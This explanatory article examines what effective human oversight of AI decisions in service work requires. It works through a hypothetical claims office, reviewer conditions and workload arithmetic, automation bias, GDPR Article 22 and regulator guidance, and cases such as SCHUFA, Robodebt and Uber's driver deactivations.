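# Human oversight of AI decisions in service work: what it requires and how to detect its erosion

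## What is human oversight of AI decisions in service work?

Human oversight of AI decisions means that people monitor an AI system's outputs, judge them and step in where needed. In service work, an AI system might recommend refusing a benefit claim, score a loan applicant or suspend a courier from a delivery platform, and a member of staff, the reviewer, checks the output at some stage. Service work here means any job in which staff make decisions about particular claimants, customers, applicants, patients or platform workers. It excludes work in cockpits and control rooms, where much of the older research on automation comes from, and decisions that concern nobody in particular, such as how many staff to put on a shift.

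Human oversight is usually defined as more than having a person present. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight requires at least one trained person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and has the authority to override them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation designates and trains people for it, and they measure its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. A record of who signed each decision is therefore not enough to show that an office has oversight.

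### One claim, from application to appeal

Consider an invented claims office with 10 reviewers. Every day an AI system there produces 1,000 recommendations, one per claim, each to pay or to refuse, and 50 of them are wrong. Each reviewer therefore gets 100 recommendations a day, about five of them wrong, and has a little under five minutes per case in an eight-hour day without breaks. (A real office would not know the figure of 50 and would have to estimate it.)

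One of the 1,000 claims comes from a woman who needs help with her rent after her employer cut her shifts. She fills in a form and uploads her payslips. The system extracts the figures, compares them with the income limit and recommends refusal, because it has counted a one-off holiday payment as part of her regular wage. The case then goes to a reviewer, who sees the recommendation, perhaps with a confidence score and a short explanation, and can open the payslips. The reviewer can accept the recommendation with one click, but an override takes longer and may require a written reason. An override means that the reviewer replaces the AI's output with a different decision.

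The office then sends her a notice. If the office has refused the claim, she can ask it to look again, and if that fails she can usually appeal to an outside body. Her chance of success depends partly on what the notice contains. The EDPS holds that the explanation should let the person understand, review and challenge the decision. "Income above the limit" hardly does that unless the notice also gives the income figure that the system used. If she saw that figure, she would probably spot the holiday pay at once, since she knows her own wages better than the reviewer does.

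### Four points at which a person can act

Offices place the person at different points in this sequence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing.

In one of the four arrangements, a reviewer must approve each AI output before it takes effect. Baum and Laux call this person a gate, though the more common label is a human "in the loop". This is the only arrangement in which somebody has to act on every case before the result affects the claimant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case approval slides into rubber-stamping when there are many cases to approve.

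Alternatively, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in, as when claims go through automatically but a supervisor can halt a payment before it leaves. This is a human "on the loop", or what Baum and Laux call a switch. On a well-known scale of automation levels, a computer that acts if a person approves is one step away from one that acts unless a person vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that this step gives the person a different kind of role, and the effect of a staffing crisis supports their argument. If half the reviewers fall ill, an office that needs approvals builds up a visible backlog, while one that relies on vetoes keeps deciding at its normal speed with less checking, and nobody outside notices.

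A third arrangement is to check a sample afterwards. Suppose the claims office let all 1,000 recommendations take effect and then examined 100 at random. The sample would contain about five of the 50 wrong ones, and the other 45 or so would go unexamined. The office could reopen the five claims and pay what it owes, but the letters would already have gone out and the claimants would already have been late with their rent. Sampling works well for improving the system's later decisions. The EDPS accepts it where volumes make full review impractical, and recommends checking more of the high-risk and low-confidence cases and drawing the sample so that it shows differences between groups. If the office holds back a day's decisions until it has checked the batch, the check comes before the decisions take effect, and Baum and Laux count it as stepping in.

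The last possibility is review on complaint. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to human review when they contest a solely automated decision, meaning one taken without meaningful human involvement. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) points out that the review also needs meaningful human input, or it is as open to challenge as the first decision. Review on complaint also reaches only people who respond. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a fraud-detection system run by Michigan's unemployment agency. MIDAS sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, charged them with fraud and, if they did not answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without any staff involvement. Complaints also give a skewed picture of errors, because someone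 who was paid by mistake has little reason to complain.

An organisation can combine these arrangements and use different ones for different decisions. Ivanov (2023), in *Automated decision-making*, would leave quick, standardised, frequent decisions to the system when errors would do little damage, and keep a person in or on the loop for complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues. On that reasoning, the claims office might pay small, clear claims automatically, check a sample of them later, and require a person to approve every refusal.

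Baum and Laux define oversight as standing outside a process and being able to correct it. A reviewer who must approve every output is part of the process, so that role alone does not make them an overseer. Baum and Laux, like Gaube and colleagues, accept that one person may hold both roles, but they warn that the roles can conflict. In the claims office, for example, the same person has to clear the queue and distrust the outputs in it. Where no separate overseer is available at the front line, Baum and Laux propose that someone independent a level up look at patterns across many cases. Gaube and colleagues likewise distinguish staff who correct single outputs from technicians who watch the system's overall behaviour and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties.

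### How decision support turns into automation

Most systems that organisations describe as having a person in charge are decision support, in which the AI recommends and a person formally decides. The person's role can be only a formality. When a reviewer opens a rent claim, for example, the system has already selected which data matter, drawn an inference from them and reduced the result to one suggestion. If the reviewer accepts the suggestion mainly because the system produced it, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regards the process as effectively equivalent to an automated one. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation".

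Automation bias, the psychological tendency to accept an automated output without weighing evidence against it, can make human oversight ineffective. Even a conscientious, well-trained reviewer can have this bias. For example, she may read "refuse, income above limit", open the payslip, see a total above the limit and close it without asking what the total includes.

The public algorithm register describes Avola, a benefits tool, as decision support that leaves the final say to the caseworker. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "shaky reassurance" because caseworkers may think the tool simply implements the law and is therefore free of the biases of data-driven systems. This is a possible risk, and the paper does not establish that Avola's caseworkers see the tool this way.

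Quasi-automation can also occur when nobody trusts the system much, because staff who doubt an output but have no permission or time to change it let through the same errors as staff who believe it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers could override the category, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the incomes that welfare recipients had reported. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices issued.

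The EDPS therefore recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as if it were deciding alone, and design its oversight to match. That seems right for the claims office too, at least until it has evidence of what its reviewers change.

### Counting what reviewers catch and what they spoil

Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring half of oversight as a signal detection task. The reviewer looks for signs that an output is wrong, among many that are correct, and can fail by missing a wrong output or by raising a false alarm over a correct one. Measuring a reviewer's work therefore takes more than one number. The table shows invented results for one day's review in the claims office.

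| Term | Meaning | Claims office, one day |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | Share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| False override rate | Share of correct AI outputs that reviewers wrongly change | 19 of 950, or 2% |
| Override rate | Share of all AI outputs that reviewers override | 49 of 1,000, or 4.9% |

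The remaining 95.1% is the agreement rate. On this day the ten reviewers miss 20 wrong recommendations and wrongly overturn 19 correct ones, so 39 final decisions are wrong, 11 fewer than the 50 that would have been wrong without review.

After review, the number of wrong decisions in this office is 50 × (1 − catch rate) + 950 × false override rate. Review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the false override rate, because the AI makes 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one. With a false override rate of 2%, reviewers who catch fewer than 38% of the wrong outputs leave the office with more wrong decisions than the AI would have made alone. The more accurate the AI is, the higher the catch rate must be relative to the false override rate.

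The override rate alone does not show whether an office has human oversight. Suppose the reviewers again override 49 outputs, but only 10 of those overrides correct a wrong output and the other 39 replace a correct output with a wrong one. The override rate is still 4.9%, but the number of wrong decisions is now 79.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious isn't a full solution either, because a decision-maker who catches more true cases will typically also raise more false alarms, as Crootof and colleagues note. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The sum above gives a wrongly refused rent claim the same weight as a small overpayment, which few people would accept. It also assumes that the only choices are to pay or refuse. When the decision is about an amount, a reviewer can replace one wrong figure with another, which overrides the AI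 without correcting the error.

### Why organisations keep a reviewer

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for keeping a person in an automated process, the most obvious being to catch errors. They cite Michigan's fraud system as a cautionary case. A later audit found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The gap suggests that review helped, though nobody assigned cases to the two routes at random and the cases may have differed. Even with review, many false accusations got through. These percentages cover only the people whom the agency accused, so they are not AI error rates as the table defines them, which would also count fraud that the system missed. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

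A second reason is that an output can follow correctly from a general rule and still be wrong for a person in unusual circumstances. In one briefing, the EDPS gives the example of a welfare system handling a claimant whose income records conflict with what they declared, or whose hardship is undocumented. The system should pass such cases to a member of staff, but the EDPS cautions against assuming that it will, because many systems have no mechanism for recognising that a case is beyond them. Gaube and colleagues give a hiring example in which an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and the errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager has a tool that warns of bad audio and can ignore the score and judge the applicant independently,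 but this safeguard works only if somebody opens the recording.

A reviewer can also explain a refusal, listen to an objection and treat the claimant as someone the office owes an answer. Crootof and colleagues distinguish between justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, linking the system to its users, and giving the public someone to hold accountable. The last function can harm reviewers, since an organisation can leave them to take the blame for errors they had no practical way to prevent.

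Legal duties under the GDPR and the EU's AI Act give organisations a further reason to involve people in consequential decisions. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes regulators who insist that this involvement be more than a "token gesture".

Some of the nine reasons have little to do with accuracy. A legislature may want a person in the process to slow it down or to preserve jobs. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely state which role they want the person to play, and nobody can tell whether the person is fulfilling a role that hasn't been stated. If the claims office employs a reviewer to explain refusals by telephone, that reviewer could do the job very well with a catch rate close to zero.

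## What does a reviewer need for oversight to be real?

A reviewer whose job is to catch wrong recommendations needs more than an override button. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and the person knows this (epistemic access), can carry the action out (self-control) and wants to (fitting intentions). The EDPS restates these four conditions as means to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency, and intentions that fit the role.

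This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but readers can test its logic on the refused rent claim, in which the AI counted a one-off holiday payment as regular wages. If each condition is necessary, removing any one of them should leave the refusal uncorrected.

### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose first that the reviewer lacks the means to intervene. She opens the payslip, spots the holiday payment and records an override, but the software that prints the notices uses the AI's recommendation instead of her decision, so the refusal still goes out. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work. An override that requires a page of justification discourages reviewers, but a determined one can still use it to help the claimant. The reviewer's screen may not show whether her override has any effect, so the office has to follow a test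 case through to the payment.

The EDPS gives an example from 2020, when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Now suppose that the override works but the reviewer lacks information. Her screen shows only a total and the words "income above the limit", so she can't tell this refusal from the correct ones. If she overrode on a hunch, she would usually spoil a correct decision, because most of the AI's recommendations are correct. Sterz and colleagues ask that a reviewer have only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. They also criticise the oversight measures listed in the 2024 text of the EU's AI Act for covering the system's output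 without mentioning its input. The rent claim supports their criticism, because the mistake lies in how the system classified a line on the payslip.

In this account, self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. A reviewer may lack it on her ninetieth case of the day, when she looks at the payslip without taking in the holiday payment. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. Telling that person to concentrate would not help much, because the lack of self-control comes from the job itself.

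The EDPS uses "agency" differently, to mean that staff have real authority to depart from a recommendation and do not fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. A tired reviewer needs shorter or more varied work, while a frightened one needs protection from her manager. An office should look for both problems, whatever it calls them.

Finally, suppose the reviewer has everything except fitting intentions. She notices the holiday payment and could correct the decision in a minute, but she clicks "accept" because her bonus depends on how many cases she closes. Unfitting intentions can also produce too many overrides. Sterz and colleagues mention staff who override outputs to feel needed, and imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who reverses the system's high rankings of people of colour. That overseer would do more harm with more power and information.

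On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk, and fitting intentions turn a responsible person into an effective one. If the office hides the payslips from its reviewers, they are not morally responsible for missing the holiday payment, however many decisions carry their names. (Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a definition of legal responsibility.)

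The account's key terms, "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, are vague. Sterz and colleagues defend this by arguing that different settings need different amounts of each. But the vagueness also means that after any missed error, somebody can say the reviewer must have lacked knowledge or attention. The conditions help an office look for the cause of a failure, but they don't predict how many wrong outputs its reviewers will catch, so the office still has to measure that.

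### Six working requirements

The table turns the four conditions into six things that an office can provide. For example, an office can support "epistemic access" by giving reviewers payslips. The EDPS or Sterz and colleagues recommend most of the six in some form.

| Requirement | Condition it mainly serves | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence other than the AI's own account | Information | The original payslips as well as the figures the system extracted |
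| Time | Information, agency | Enough minutes to read the file |
| Knowledge of the field | Information | Knowing which payments count as income |
| Knowledge of the system's failures | Information | Knowing that the system mishandles one-off payments |
| Written permission to disagree | Means to intervene, agency | A rule that reviewers may override without asking a manager |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Agency, intentions | Targets that do not punish the extra minutes an override takes |

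The first requirement matters because an explanation can repeat the mistake it is meant to expose. If the system's explanation for refusing the claim is that monthly wages exceed the limit, it is wrong even though it is coherent and easy to read. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Seeing any output first can also anchor reviewers, so that they notice mainly the evidence that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues and the EDPS therefore both discuss having reviewers form their own view of a case before seeing the system's answer.

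Sterz and colleagues decided against making competence a fifth condition, because it roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. An office still has to train reviewers in both the rules and the system's weaknesses. Someone with twenty years in benefits may know the rule on holiday pay but not that the system breaks it, while the technician who maintains the system may know that it handles irregular payments poorly but not which of them the rules exclude. The EDPS recommends showing staff a sample of cases the system got wrong and teaching them how to respond. It cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias.

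The EDPS observes that many organisations deploy these systems without clear protocols, so staff don't know whether they may challenge an output. Written permission gives a reviewer something to show a manager who discourages overrides, as some managers did in the Polish job centres. The document should also say what counts as a good decision where the rules leave room for judgment, because a reviewer with no standard to appeal to will find it hard to defend disagreeing with the system.

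*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the AI should not harm a reviewer's career when she has a target for the number of cases completed. Even a small disadvantage can matter. An override takes longer than an acceptance, so a reviewer who often disagrees falls behind her colleagues. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to justify themselves can make people more attentive, but that having to file a report after each override can also lead them to accept doubtful outputs. The office could reduce this effect by also asking for a short reason for a random share of acceptances.

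### The time budget

Time is the easiest of the six requirements to check because the office only has to do some arithmetic. A reviewer who works an eight-hour day with an hour of breaks has 420 minutes for 100 cases, or 4.2 minutes a case. If each file takes 10 minutes to read, she can properly review 42 cases and has no time for the other 58.

Across the ten reviewers, that makes 420 proper reviews for 1,000 recommendations. If they pick files at random, even perfect readers would catch only about 21 of the 50 wrong recommendations, or 42%. To reach the 60% catch rate in the earlier table, perhaps each reviewer reads 35 files in full and gives the other 65 a minute each, which takes 415 minutes. The reviewers would then read 17 or 18 of the 50 wrong recommendations in full, and would have to catch more than a third of the rest in one minute each. That is plausible if many of the errors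 are obvious, but misclassified holiday pay is hard to spot.

Review time also depends on the kind of case. The EDPS contrasts checking that a picture shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether the picture shows a traffic offence. Likewise, a reviewer can match a name to an identity document in seconds but may need several minutes to decide whether a payment is regular. An office should time its own reviewers on each kind of case before it sets a quota.

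In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants who were short of time put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the output. They also adjusted their checking to the stakes and to their confidence in the AI. That is a reasonable way to use limited time, but in a benefit office it leaves each reviewer to decide privately which claimants get a careful reading.

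In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists, all of whom had graded student work before. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded, or just under 15 seconds an answer. Most set out to regrade every answer and compare their marks with the AI's. All four groups later judged this unachievable and proposed checking a subset instead, such as answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or answers from students who would fail on the AI's marks.

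The claims office could also choose openly which recommendations to read in full. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 recommendations are refusals. Reading all of those in full would take 3,000 of the office's 4,200 minutes and leave about 1.7 minutes for each recommendation to pay. The office would miss more overpayments, but it would protect the people whom a mistake hurts most. Selecting the cases where the AI reports low confidence takes less time but is less safe, because the system may report complete confidence when it wrongly counts holiday pay as income.

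The alternative is to hire more reviewers. At 10 minutes a file, 1,000 files take 10,000 minutes, which is a day's work for 24 reviewers. If an office keeps ten reviewers and doesn't choose which files they should read, it is in effect choosing to have them skim.

### What the later studies add

The framework of Gaube and colleagues builds on the four conditions and makes it easier to locate a failure. It divides the reviewer's monitoring into three steps. The relevant information must be available, she must detect it, and she must interpret it correctly. In the rent claim, she may have no access to the payslip, she may overlook the holiday payment on its second page, or she may see the payment but not know that it doesn't count. The first failure calls for access, the second for a better screen or more time, and the third for training. An office that knows only that its reviewers lack "information"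 might choose the wrong remedy.

Gaube and colleagues also separate a reviewer's capability to intervene from the feasibility of intervening. Capability includes authority, skill and willingness. Feasibility depends on the burdens of acting in the circumstances, such as effort and delay. A reviewer with full authority to override may still have to spend 15 minutes filling in forms for each override. At 4.2 minutes a case, that is enough time to review more than three other claimants' cases.

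The framework includes a template where an organisation records who monitors what, which signals they use, and who may intervene. When Gaube and colleagues filled it in for a hiring system, they found that two people were formally designated as overseers and that each might leave the work to the other. Finding this problem is useful, but Gaube and colleagues filled in the examples themselves and did not test whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

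The four conditions leave out how the reviewer understands her own job, which Faas and colleagues address. Their participants knew that they were supposed to oversee the AI, but some slipped back into grading because the answers looked like the exams they had always graded. One said that switching from grading to oversight would have been easier with more information about the system. When the groups designed their own screens, some removed the "accept" button for individual answers because it prompted them to judge every one.

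Several participants also felt useless, bored or tired. One who focused on keeping students from failing because of an AI error had a better time than the others. Faas and colleagues connect this with research on work design, which finds that people stay motivated when their work is varied, makes sense to them, gives them some control, connects them with others and doesn't overload them. They suggest that reviewers are more likely to have fitting intentions if they find the job satisfying. The claims office might, for instance, tell reviewers what happened to the claimants whose refusals they corrected.

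This evidence is thin. The participants were 12 students and researchers who had never used AI for grading and did the task only once. The workshops collected their experiences and designs but did not count the errors they found. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study that continues this line of research, notes that most empirical work on people and AI has consisted of short laboratory studies. Still, boredom in a 20-minute exercise suggests that boredom could be a problem in a job that lasts all year.

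### Can an office require good intentions?

An employer can more easily require a reviewer to read the payslip than to care about the result. Sterz and colleagues note that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the AI Act, which regulates people's actions rather than their motives. The EDPS nevertheless says operators should try to make the system's decisions fair and free of undue harm, and recommends ethical training and clearly defined roles. It adds that the organisation partly shapes operators' intentions through pressure over time, cost and profit.

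Robodebt, which had targets for the number of debt notices, supports that addition. According to the EDPS, the staff had the power in theory to override the notices, and the understanding to do so. Bad intentions among the people the agency happened to hire would be an odd explanation for the result.

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, suggests that such pressure need not come as an order. As the EDPS reports it, the experiment involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system that wasn't, and some received none. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had spelled those interests out. Training staff to be fair will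 probably not work in a company where every other signal favors profit.

Good intentions therefore depend mostly on the organisation, which has to set targets that a well-meaning reviewer can meet. If a claims office pays reviewers for closed cases, they lose money by reviewing claims properly, and lecturing them on fairness doesn't change that. Sterz and colleagues still allow for shared responsibility, so a reviewer who sees the holiday payment, has the time and authority to act, and refuses the claim anyway is responsible along with the manager who set the target.

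Some reviewers will have bad intentions even in a well-run office, and the office usually cannot tell in advance which ones. The EDPS discusses institutionalised distrust, which means designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. In Johann Laux's version, several people share in decisions, supervisory roles rotate, and those affected can challenge the outcome in court. The claims office could start modestly by having a second reviewer decide some of the same claims without seeing the first decision, which would help the claimant whether the first reviewer was malicious, frightened or tired.

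## What does the law count as meaningful human involvement?

The legal rights of the woman whose rent claim the office refused depend on what the reviewer did with her case. EU data protection law treats the refusal as a person's decision if the reviewer weighed the payslips before agreeing with the AI. If the reviewer only clicked "accept", the refusal may be a solely automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies.

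### What an organisation gains by having a reviewer

Article 22 covers decisions that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as refusing them a benefit. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Any law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards. The organisation must also tell people that the decision is automated and give them meaningful information about the system's logic and the likely consequences.

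*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement. The rest of the GDPR still applies. An organisation that can show such involvement therefore needs no exception, doesn't have to offer a further human review under Article 22, and has less to disclose about the system. This gives it a reason to overstate the reviewer's role, and it holds nearly all the evidence of what the reviewer did. Joint guidelines from European regulators, which the Dutch authority quotes, warn that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

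The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. If the claims office says its ten reviewers make the decisions, it should expect a court or regulator to ask for evidence.

### When the score comes from another company

Sometimes the person who makes the decision works for one company and the algorithm belongs to another. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

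The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would then have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

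The judges did not define "strongly". This matters to any office that buys its recommendations from a supplier, because the supplier's output could count as the decision even though the office employs reviewers. A high agreement rate would not show whether reviewers rely strongly on that output. In the claims office the AI is right 95% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 95% of cases. Better evidence would be what happens to the other 5%, and whether reviewers ever refuse or pay a claim based on evidence that the system did not use.

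National authorities have since applied Article 22 to credit scores several times. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (PPC Land, 2026) lists a September 2025 Austrian ruling against automated credit scoring indicators and a November 2025 German order requiring SCHUFA to explain individual calculations. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

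### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The best-known ruling on reviewers who were supposed to check an algorithm concerns four Uber drivers. Uber had closed their accounts for fraud and told them the decision was final. In its defence, Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of a risk team then made the decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings.

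This arrangement looks sound on paper, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted it in 2021. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the argument at that stage was mostly about whether the decision was "solely" automated, and Uber answered that its Operational Risk team had made it. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports Uber's claim that a specialised team had investigated each case thoroughly.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023, holding that Uber had decided three of the four cases by automated means alone. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the judges found no proof that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, the judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a first warning and temporary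 block, and the conversation had then determined whether the driver kept their account.

Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, describes the judgment as a rejection of Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop". Its account is not neutral, because one of its members advised the drivers' lawyer, but BDK Advokati reports the same result for the three drivers.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview with the driver before closing the account. The judges thought the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. This is a fairly modest standard. An interview shows that a person took part and that the driver had a chance to object, but it doesn't show that the interviewer understood the software's findings or would have gone against them. In the claims office, though, even a short telephone call might have revealed the holiday payment.

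The Court of Appeal also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold all information about how it had reached the decisions. Uber did not comply in time. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

### The fine of August 2026

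Three years later, on 21 August 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens announced a far larger fine against Uber, €824,990,000, over a different set of decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

The fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the investigation. The Dutch authority treated all of them as automated decisions because of what the CNIL calls a "complete absence of human intervention". It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at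 the decisions first.

Uber disputes part of this. It told Toby Sterling of Reuters, who saw the decision, that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed. No court had given a final judgment by 8 October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, published its summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

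The appeal could well change the amount. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or faced a legal challenge. The fine gives little guidance on how good a review has to be, because according to the regulator nobody reviewed anything. The 2023 judgment is more useful to an organisation that already employs reviewers.

### What regulators look for

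Two regulators have tried to spell out what a reviewer must do. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, interprets this phrase in its guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), which it revised on 31 March 2026 and which was still a draft in June 2026.

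The ICO proposes five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these every time they decide about a person, and wants the organisation to record how they were involved. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. In an ICO example that does count, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. Involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision, so an appeal that corrects the rent refusal a month later would not change the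 status of the original refusal.

Most of the ICO's criteria correspond to the means and information that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. The criteria don't mention time, or what happens to a reviewer who disagrees too often. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens addresses both in its consultation draft of March 2025. It sets no minimum time because the right amount depends on the decision, but it says human intervention becomes less meaningful when there is less time for it. It cites content moderators at a large social network who had a few seconds for each item. Researchers hesitated to call them decision-makers.

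The Dutch authority also looks for practical obstacles that keep reviewers from using their formal powers. In one of its examples, a manager gets an alert that an employee is underperforming and immediately sees that the system has named the wrong person, but nobody has ever told the manager how to correct the error. In another, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells both its reviewers and the designers of its algorithm not to side with the policyholder too often. This puts pressure on the reviewers to decide against policyholders, even if they have full authority to approve claims.

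The authority says reviewers should be able to add facts that the algorithm left out, as well as check the data it used. Otherwise, their decision could still count as solely automated. An algorithm might flag an amount as fraudulent because of a misplaced comma that a person would recognise as a typing error. An address field might be empty because the person's address is protected. In such cases the reviewer may have to contact the person, although the authority notes that people can find further questions intrusive.

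The authority published its final guidance in July 2025 and announced it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The consultation draft is explicitly not a checklist, and neither regulator's guidance binds a court. Still, the claims office can usefully compare its own day with the criteria. If each reviewer reads 35 files in full and skims the other 65, there is a good case that about 350 of the day's decisions had meaningful human involvement. The other 650 would be doubtful, because a reviewer who never opens the payslips can hardly take them into account.

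### Are spot checks enough?

The ICO and the EDPS seem to disagree about checking only a sample of decisions. The EDPS accepts this for large volumes, but under the ICO's draft, ad hoc spot checks don't count as meaningful involvement because the unchecked decisions will have had no human involvement.

Both can be right, because the EDPS discusses how to supervise a system and the ICO discusses how to classify a decision about one person. If the claims office checks a random 100 of its 1,000 recommendations, the other 900 claimants still get a decision that nobody checked. The ICO specifically objects to "ad hoc" checks, but its reasoning applies equally to a carefully designed sample.

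The office may still use sampling, provided that it treats the unchecked decisions as solely automated. Under the EU's Article 22, each of the 900 decisions would then have to be authorised by statute, necessary for a contract or based on explicit consent. The UK rules are looser. An organisation can automate a decision on the GDPR's ordinary grounds unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, or relies on a legal basis called recognised legitimate interest. It must then tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British organisation therefore has less reason to pretend that someone reviewed every case.

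Targeted review raises the same issue. If an office reviews all 300 refusals and lets the 700 payments through, people check the decisions most likely to hurt someone. But the 700 payments would still be solely automated, and the ICO lists approving a benefit, as well as refusing one, as a decision with legal effect. Some of those claimants may have been paid too little and would want the safeguards.

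An office with too few reviewers to consider all 1,000 cases properly would do better to admit that it automates some decisions and provide the safeguards. An office that believes every decision needs human involvement may respond to the ICO's position by having its reviewers skim every case, but skimming wouldn't meet the ICO's criteria either. Safeguards that people must request only help those who know about them. In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

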